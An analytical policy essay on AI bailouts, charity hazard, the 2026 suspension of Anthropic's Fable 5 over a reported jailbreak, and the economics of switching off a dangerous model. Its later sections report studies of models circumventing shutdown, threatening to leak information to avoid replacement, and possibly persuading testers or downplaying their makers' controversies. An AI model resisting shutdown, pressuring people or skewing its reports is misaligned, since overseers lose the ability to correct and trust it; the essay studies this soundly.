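| Size | Over $1 trillion of commitments at OpenAI alone | Mostly future purchases, which a failed company would not make |
| Connections | The same few companies are suppliers, investors and customers | Many of them have large profits to absorb a loss |
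| Substitutes | Competitors may lack spare computers | At least five US frontier companies |
| Activity across borders | Foreign governments have infrastructure deals with OpenAI | Foreign customers can also choose other models |
| Complexity | Special-purpose vehicles hide who bears the risk | No large book of derivatives like AIG's |

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, said of companies like OpenAI, "they're not banks. They're not too big to fail" (Harikrishnan, 2025, *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*). Furman also advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues. He expected a failure to resemble the end of the 1990s dot-com boom, which led to a shallow recession. The housing crash was worse because banks, insurers and money market funds all held mortgage securities they had thought were safe.

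The difference in borrowing supports Furman. Investment banks in 2008 had $30 to $40 of assets for each dollar of equity, while most large technology companies had borrowed little by comparison in late 2025. According to Mind Matters, OpenAI's failure would not have bankrupted its creditors. A company that borrows with long-term bonds also can't suffer a run like the ones at Bear Stearns and Lehman, because its lenders have to wait until the bonds mature to be repaid.

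The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group critical of the AI industry, also considers it unlike banking. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the group's 2026 report, argues that a crash would not carry a comparable risk of contagion and that the government could deal with the damage in better ways than a bailout.

The opposing argument, that AI providers are indispensable, starts from how much of the economy is now tied to AI. Steve Eisman, an investor who bet against the housing market before 2008, said in August 2026 that the US would go into "an immediate recession" if OpenAI failed tomorrow, though he was not predicting that it would (Benzinga's *Big Short Legend Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Failure Could Trigger 'Immediate Recession'* (2026)). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that in an OpenAI crisis the "whole interlocking structure just freezes solid."

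The dot-com comparison may also understate the risk. In March 2026 eight technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500's value, according to Open Markets, compared with 15% for the top eight at the dot-com peak. The US stock market was worth more than 210% of GDP, up from 150% at that peak. If American households lost $10 trillion on their shares and spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, they would cut their spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP.

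A fall like that could cause a recession even without a chain of defaults. But rescuing an AI company would be an odd remedy, because the government could support households directly. The case for a rescue is stronger if the losses would reach fragile lenders. A Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, pointed out that the few hundred billion dollars of debt AI companies issue is small next to the nearly $32 trillion market for US Treasury bonds. However, Lehman's debts were also in the hundreds of billions, and one fund's small holding of them set off a run on money market funds.

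Furman is probably right that competitors would take over if one AI company failed for reasons of its own. His argument is weaker if investors lose faith in all AI companies at once, since the competitors would be short of money too. Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because so many deals and so much of investors' optimism depend on OpenAI.

### From "backstop" to "no bailout"

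The public debate about an AI bailout began on November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for the company's data center financing. She said a government guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" (Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech*). If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, for example, OpenAI would save $4 billion a year and taxpayers would carry the risk of default.

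Friar withdrew the remark within a day. Sacks said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and other officials said the government was not considering a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that if the company got things wrong and couldn't fix them, "we should fail".

But OpenAI had asked the White House for loan guarantees and tax credits in a letter nine days before Friar's remark. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to help. Leicht thinks OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout comes, because lenders feel safer and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support.

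Leicht still considers a bailout unlikely, for four reasons. AI companies employ far fewer people than the carmakers did, and a crash would cast doubt on their strategic value. If one failed, other companies could take over its data centers and hire its staff. AI is also unpopular, so a bailout would be unpopular too.

Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession." Both statements can be true if the government would let one company fail but not the whole industry. This is the "too many to fail" problem, and it gives AI companies a reason to make the same bets as their competitors.

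Opposition to a bailout had spread across party lines by November 2026. In his *Wall Street Journal* article that month, Schiff asked Congress to make clear that "no company is too big to fail". The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject public funds under any circumstances. *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) made a conservative case against repeating the 2008 bailouts. Senator Ron Wyden took a less absolute position, telling Quartz that he would not approve a rescue without strict oversight in place first.

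These pledges have the same time-inconsistency problem as earlier pledges about banks. But pledges from Congress may matter more than those from the White House, because a large rescue of an AI company would probably need a new law. The Federal Reserve can no longer lend to a single failing firm, and the FDIC can take over only financial companies.

Smaller forms of support might not need new approval from Congress. In 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, largely by turning grants that Congress had already approved into shares. By November 2026 there was talk of similar stakes in AI companies (Kyrylenko (2026), *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*). Furman opposes them because investors would see a stake as a sign that the government would step in if the company got into trouble.

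Critics now use the word "bailout" loosely. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, apply it to a bill that benefits the AI sector. Others applied it to Huang's return, because Nvidia said that its board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" before reinstating him (Common Dreams). Neither was a rescue in the sense used here, because neither kept a failing firm in business. But Nvidia's value rose by more than $800 billion in a day, which may encourage investors to expect help from Washington.

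### Charity hazard

A promise not to cover investors' losses doesn't settle who pays if an AI system causes a disaster. Trout argues that such disasters create charity hazard, the moral hazard of expecting government help, because governments end up as the insurer of last resort for catastrophes but often don't charge for it.

Suppose a precaution costs an AI company $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 5% to 3%. The precaution prevents $2 billion of damage on average, so a company that would have to pay for the whole disaster takes it. If the government would pay for $60 billion of the damage, the precaution saves the company only $0.8 billion on average, less than it costs, so the company has no financial reason to take it. The government could restore the incentive by charging a premium that fell by $1.2 billion if the company took the precaution.

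Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI:

- **A large enough disaster.** The harm must be big enough to trigger an emergency response from the government. Trout considers this condition met until researchers can rule out threats such as AI-assisted biological attacks or AI agents that disable critical infrastructure.
- **A critical enough industry.** People must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. Trout thinks this is increasingly likely, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as critical.

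His evidence for the second condition is mostly about how officials see AI, and does not show that AI companies are already taking less care. He finds some support in other industries. After 2001 the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism without charging them based on their risk, and there is evidence that these insurers became less careful than insurers under similar programs abroad. Concern about charity hazard also led the government to phase out its promise to cover nuclear operators' liability. Yet both programs led private companies to buy or sell more insurance, so a government backstop can also lead companies to bear more of the risk themselves.

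The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill is weaker support. Trout's brief look at it suggests that the government gave the companies responsible little charity, though they relied on its emergency services. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers and works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although his employer did not fund the research. He notes that a disaster might bring a backlash instead of a bailout.

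After a disaster, a government can help the company responsible indirectly, by containing the damage and compensating victims without recovering the cost, which spares the company part of the bill. Few politicians would promise to withhold that kind of help. Gizmodo reported that on the day of Friar's remark, Altman predicted that the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" for AI. He later said that he had meant catastrophes such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the AI companies that the government would not be their "liability shield" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). To keep that promise, the government would have to make them pay for the damage even if the bill threatened to bankrupt them.

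## What happened when a government switched off a leading AI model?

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using the newest model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users, and access did not return until July 1. It was the first time a government had blocked a leading AI model already in use, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026). Most customers coped easily, but the model had been on sale for only three days.

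### The order

On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available.

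At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give foreign nationals access to either version, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains.

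Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). GitHub removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

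### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities.

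Anthropic replied that these vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested at least eight other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop hackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and it tested only what Amazon had reported. A skilled intelligence agency might have used the same weakness to do more.

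The company also argued more broadly that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but says they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

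More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Export lawyers also doubted that the government had the authority to impose them. Lutnick had relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies, invoking a power that the Commerce Department had apparently never used. But customers use AI models over the internet, and export rules generally do not cover remote access.

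Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. When a lawmaker asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler would not confirm it but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). He said the department had assessed the risk itself.

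The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashes, whereas the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within three days, though there were no known victims. The department could move this fast partly because it did not have to persuade anyone else. Acting alone is useful in an emergency, but it also meant nobody outside the department had to check whether the danger was real.

### What customers lost

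Few users can have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, although Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *Total Recall*, an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, found that most companies had not yet built the model into their products. They could return to the model they had used the week before.

Suppose a company gives its AI model 1,000 programming tasks a week. Fable 5 completes 950 of them and Opus 4.8 completes 900, so if the company loses Fable 5 and switches to Opus 4.8, it completes 50 fewer tasks a week. If the government had instead ordered every Claude model off, and competitors with models as good as Opus 4.8 could take on only 70% of the tasks, the company would complete 630. That is 320 fewer than with Fable 5, a loss more than six times as large.

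Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch back, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). Many businesses were slow to return to Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Business Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports that most companies needed a model only for everyday tasks, and early users had complained about its price and oversensitive safeguards.

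The organizations using Mythos 5 for cyber defense probably lost more, because they had received it for work that Fable 5's safeguards would often block. But they could presumably return to the earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had offered since April.

A later suspension could do much more damage. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research group, warned in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that a decision in Washington could cut European hospitals, energy companies and banks off from services they need. Gartner advised companies to choose a backup for each task in advance, and expected people to take over some of the work that older models could not do.

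### Why did the model come back?

On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those requests to Opus 4.8.

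Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would let officials test its most capable models, and their safeguards, before release.
- It would quickly tell them about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would help develop a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's repair of the fault is the simplest explanation for the model's return, but it may not be a complete one. Lutnick wrote that the company had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks", according to Frenkel and Swanson. The repair dealt with one jailbreak, though, while Lutnick's first letter was about foreign military intelligence. An intelligence agency could find uses for a leading model besides hacking, yet from July 1 foreigners could use Fable 5 again without a license. Either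 officials had mainly been worried about hacking, or they decided to accept the remaining risk.

Bargaining probably also played a part. Some of Anthropic's commitments went well beyond repairing this model and covered future ones, although the company had already been working with the government on testing. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had set up a voluntary program for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the program.

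There is less evidence that the government backed down because the economy depended on the model. Officials restored Mythos 5 to American organizations first, perhaps because they wanted it for cyber defense. But those organizations also posed the least risk of passing it to a foreign military, so restoring their access first fits the government's stated reasons equally well.

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so outsiders cannot compare the danger officials saw in June with the danger that remained in July. No one can know whether the government would have kept Fable 5 off for a year if Anthropic had failed to repair it, or how long officials would have resisted complaints from companies that could not work without the model.

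### Withdrawing models that people had used for longer

Two other cases involved models that users had relied on for months or years.

| Withdrawal | Time in use | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Returned on July 1 |
| Claude at the Pentagon, February 2026 | Since 2024 | Up to six months | Still excluded from contracts |
| Claude at other federal agencies, February 2026 | About six months under a government-wide deal | None at most agencies | A court blocked the ban in March |
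| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | Returned for paying users within days |

The government's dispute with Anthropic in February was about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, partly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and made two threats that were hard to reconcile. He might declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

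When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. The military had built Claude into some of its platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Trump also threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. So the Pentagon called the company a danger to national security while insisting on its services until the military could replace them. This is better evidence of dependence than anything in the Fable 5 case.

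Civilian agencies moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. It was only after the order came that the health department told its staff to find out which work depended on Claude. Agencies that could drop Claude this quickly probably did not need it for much essential work.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government-wide ban on March 26 (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). By April officials were discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use Mythos. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross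 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)).

Hegseth had also declared Anthropic a risk under a second law, and the government won that case. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the declaration during what it called "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. They could still use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. The court upheld the declaration by 2 to 1 in September. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and in late November Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

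The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down or change a model once it was on the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If a model on the Pentagon's systems proved dangerous, the Pentagon itself would have to switch it off.

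OpenAI, not a government, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Software developers could still use the older model. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying users.

GPT-5 did better on most tests, so by that measure these users had a good substitute, but they wanted GPT-4o's personality. That personality was also a known risk. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and families later sued, alleging that the model had encouraged suicidal users. The reversal shows how quickly a company may give in to customers who miss a product. It does not show that OpenAI would have restored a model it considered too dangerous, because OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for safety reasons in August.

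OpenAI did not face this problem when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor safety tests, because it had not released the model and nobody depended on it. It had finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

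## Where does the bank analogy fail for a dangerous AI provider?

By the time a bank is insolvent, most of the damage has already happened, and new capital can cover the losses. A dangerous AI model may not have hurt anyone yet, so switching it off could still prevent the harm. Money would not make the model safer, and the risk would continue for as long as it ran.

That is a reason to treat a dangerous model more harshly than a failing bank, but other differences make a model harder to switch off than a bank is to close.

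### The company can survive without the model

An AI company can withdraw one model for a few weeks and keep selling others, whereas a bank can't stop taking deposits for that long because deposits fund its loans. Anthropic withdrew a model this way in June 2026. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls the period a "roughly three-week freeze".

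Officials can therefore keep the company open without keeping its dangerous model running. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year before paying its lenders, $7 billion of it from the dangerous model, and owes the lenders $5 billion this year. If it withdraws the model, it will be $2 billion short. A public loan of $2 billion would make it easier to switch the model off, because the company could stay open while repairing it, much as public money kept TEPCO open while its reactors were off.

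Customers may also have substitutes, since most need an AI service more than they need one particular model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan to halt the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones, partly to make the halt cheaper and more popular. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt. The plan assumes that existing models are fairly safe, so it would help less if the dangerous model were one that customers had used for years.

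### Backlash after a disaster

Trout argues that a disaster may bring a backlash against an industry instead of a bailout, and calls the two "mutually exclusive to an extent". His examples are the nuclear accidents at Fukushima and Three Mile Island. A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes, and American regulators did not approve another new reactor until 2012.

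Trout thinks an AI disaster could hurt the whole AI industry. Owners of American nuclear plants understood that one careless operator could ruin them all in the same way. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and the other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle. A banking crisis, by contrast, makes people angry with bankers, but they still want their deposits to be safe.

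Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that a government would switch off something already in use. The backlash mainly stopped new reactors, while most existing ones kept running. The undamaged reactor on the same site restarted in 1985. After an AI disaster, a government might similarly block the next model and leave the current ones running. It could also give the industry cheap loans or contracts to help it recover, which Trout counts as a form of charity.

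A backlash also requires people to blame AI. If someone used a model to help create a dangerous virus, investigators might never establish what the model had contributed. Scientists still disagree about where the COVID-19 virus came from.

### If officials do nothing, the model stays on

If nobody intervenes, a bank that can't pay its depositors will close, but a dangerous model will keep running. Officials who hesitate have therefore in effect chosen to keep the model. The pledges against an AI bailout don't change this, because they concern what the Revolving Door Project calls the industry's "financial precarity". A government could keep such a pledge and still leave a dangerous model on, since it need not spend any money to do so.

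The evidence of danger will often be in dispute too. A bank facing a run exhausts its cash within days, which settles whether it can pay its depositors. Nothing comparable shows that a model is dangerous before it does serious harm. When the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of the fault.

Barnett expects similar disagreements about models that can automate AI research, because they are less obviously dangerous than a model that can, say, help build a weapon. The company has its own reasons to doubt the evidence. Dahlgren points out in *Just switch it off* that withdrawing a model reduces profit and market share and brings bad publicity. Governments may therefore not be worried enough to act until there is an emergency, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

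### Rivals may have the same flaw

When Washington Mutual failed, its customers moved to JPMorgan and were safe there. Moving a dangerous AI provider's customers to another company makes them safer only if the new company's model does not have the same flaw.

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between them were 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. One likely reason is that all three learned from much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved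 results less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose each of five providers' models has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five models have one is 0.001%. But if half of each model's risk comes from a training method that all five providers use, the chance is about 5%. The number of providers may therefore overstate how much choice customers have, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

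These studies do not show that the models share dangerous flaws, because a wrong forecast or a faulty program is not a catastrophe. Some experiments cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) come closer to showing this. They were set in fictional companies, and models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. If every leading model shared a dangerous flaw, the government would have to switch off all of them or tolerate the flaw.

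### Fear of falling behind

Governments sometimes rescue a company because of its strategic value. Leicht gives the example of Lockheed, which the US government rescued in 1971 because the military needed it. AI companies can make a similar argument about China.

In May 2026, President Trump planned to sign an order setting up voluntary government tests of powerful models 90 days before their release. He canceled it hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). The version he signed two weeks later cut the period to 30 days. He would probably see withdrawing a leading model for months as a bigger threat to the American lead than voluntary testing.

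Experts put the American lead over China in AI at a few months in January 2026, according to Tuquero's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (2026). But if one American company withdrew a model while its competitors kept theirs, the country would lose little of that lead. The fear of falling behind China is more reasonable if all the American models share a flaw and the Chinese ones keep running.

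Sheehan doubts that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI. China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years, and its companies largely caught up in that time. He does not credit the rules for this, and says they initially delayed some models by several months. His evidence is about checks before release, so we can learn less from it about withdrawing a model that companies already use.

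Rivalry can also be a reason to switch a model off. The Commerce Department, for example, cited the risk from Chinese military intelligence when it acted against Fable 5.

### No liquidator can keep the work going

Carillion's liquidator could keep its cleaners at work because the cleaning was safe. A liquidator who kept a dangerous model running would prolong the danger, so the model's work has to stop at once unless another model or a person can take it over.

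Few laws deal with a crisis at a dangerous AI provider. An opinion article in The Progressive (2026) named California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the state measures that come closest. They call for yearly safety plans, whistleblower protections and penalties for companies that don't comply, but they are designed for routine oversight rather than a crisis.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people recognize the danger in time, the dangerous activity is on machines they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. If hospitals and power companies relied on the model, switching it off might create such a hazard. It also might not stop work that the model had already passed to other systems.

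### Could the model affect the decision?

Some researchers think a capable AI system might resist being switched off, or might influence the people deciding whether to switch it off, whereas a bank's bad loans can't do anything to keep the bank open. The evidence for this hypothesis is limited.

The usual argument is that an AI system can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that such a system would act early to prevent shutdown. A government that waited until a model was clearly dangerous might then be unable to shut it down. Conitzer discusses giving AI systems the goal of being switched off, but this also has risks. For example, a system might create other powerful systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded.

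The philosopher David Thorstad (2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*) thinks the usual argument needs further assumptions about what the system values and how strongly. A system may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh staying on. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals it might have.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With the strongest instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

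A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated this shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so the models may have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome, either. The original experiment shows that models sometimes avoid a shutdown, but it is weak evidence that one would do so to protect a catastrophic plan.

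It is easier to imagine an AI system influencing the decision whether to rescue its maker. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that a system could lead its testers to misread their results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can be persuasive, and *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. An official who asks a model to summarize the case against its maker might therefore get a summary that understates it, even if the model has no goal of preserving itself.

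The company could also use its models to lobby, whereas banks that lobby have to pay people to write the arguments. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

A government can lose control even if the model always obeys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a government that wants to turn a model off but can't do without it has lost some control.

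### Adding the hazard to the comparison

A financial rescue is cheaper on average if R + M, the cost of the rescue plus later moral hazard, is less than F + pL, the direct loss from a failure plus the average cost of a wider crisis. A dangerous model adds another cost to the rescue. Let h be the chance that the model causes a catastrophe within a year, and H the cost of that catastrophe. Keeping the company and its model going for a year is then cheaper only if

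R + M + hH < F + pL

Suppose that R is $40 billion, F is $10 billion, p is 3% and L is $2,000 billion, and leave out moral hazard. If the model is safe, the rescue costs $40 billion and closing the company costs $70 billion (10 + 60), so the rescue is cheaper. If h is 1% and H is $10,000 billion, the rescue costs $140 billion (40 + 100), so closing the company is cheaper.

In this example, the rescue does more expected harm than good whenever h is above 0.3%. To be 95% confident that h is lower, officials would need to see similar models run for a total of about 1,000 years without a catastrophe. They will never have such a record, because companies replace their models every few months.

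H is just as uncertain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a cost of $2,260 billion for one scenario, in which AI systems disrupt the power grid and leave 5% to 15% of electricity demand in Europe and the United States unmet. With that figure, the rescue costs 62.6 and is narrowly the better option. Some researchers, including Barnett, think the worst case is human extinction, and no dollar figure can represent that well.

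A cautious official therefore has no clearly safer choice with a dangerous AI provider. With a bank, an official who feared the worst would choose the rescue, because only closing the bank risked a general crisis. Closing an AI company could also cause an economic crisis, but keeping its dangerous model running could cause a catastrophe, and the official could be blamed for either.

The result changes again if customers move to competing models with the same flaw, because closing the company then removes much less of the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 1% to 0.8%. Closing the company then costs 150 (70 + 80), more than the 140 for the rescue.

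### A rescue can use up options

Rescuing a bank usually keeps options open, but with an AI model, withdrawal may do this better, because a company can store the model and restart it later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Keeping a dangerous model on may make it harder to stop later, because thieves or employees could copy it. Barnett notes that companies may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, and that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Some of this risk exists as soon as the company has trained the model, so switching the model off does not remove the risk completely.

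Customers also become more dependent on the model over time. If another year of use doubled the harm from closing the company, from 70 to 140, a rescue that was clearly too dangerous this year would next year do no more harm than closure, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

A short delay can still make sense. At a hazard of 100 a year, three more months add 25, for a total of 65. That is slightly less than the 70 for closing at once, provided customers have safe alternatives by the end of the three months.

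### Three possible outcomes

A government that finds a leading model dangerous can save both the company and the model, save the company but withdraw the model, or end both. The table compares the average costs in billions of dollars, with h at 1% and H at $10,000 billion. It assumes customers can return to the company's older, safe models if the company survives. The direct loss is then still $10 billion, but the chance of a wider crisis falls from 3% to 0.5%.

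| Outcome | Support for the company | Hazard over a year | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and model saved | 40 | 100 | 0 | 140 |
| Company saved, model withdrawn | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Both ended | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Withdrawing only the model has the lowest total here because customers can use the older models. If they could not, the disruption would be 70 and the total 110, so ending both would have a lower total. If h were only 0.1%, saving both would be the best choice, with a total of 50.

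The bank analogy predicts that the government would save both the company and the model, because rescued banks almost always kept offering the same services. Even when officials closed a bank, they usually looked for another bank to take over its accounts. For an AI company, the equivalent would be selling the dangerous model to another company.

Cases in which the product itself was dangerous suggest that the company would survive but its model would be shut down. Boeing and TEPCO both survived long shutdowns of their products, and Anthropic survived a short one. But in each case, most customers had a substitute.

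## What would make it possible to switch off an indispensable AI provider?

A government can withdraw a dangerous model more easily if customers have a safe substitute. In the earlier example, withdrawal cost the economy $20 billion with a substitute and $70 billion without one. If a catastrophe would cost $10,000 billion, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 0.2% a year if customers have a substitute, or 0.7% a year if they don't. Several proposals would prepare substitutes in advance.

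### A weaker model in reserve

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker or better understood model ready to take over when they switch off the main one. Hospitals similarly keep backup generators for power cuts. Without such a rule, providers would probably prepare too little, because they would pay for the fallback while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

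Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch its network for attacks, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack. The provider warns the company and immediately switches the company's requests to an older model, with the instructions rewritten for that model. The company calls in security staff to check the older model's work. The provider restores the newer model only after finding and fixing the fault.

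Unlike its competitors, the provider would probably have enough computers for this, because the chips that ran the withdrawn model would be free. But the provider and its customers would need to answer several questions in advance:

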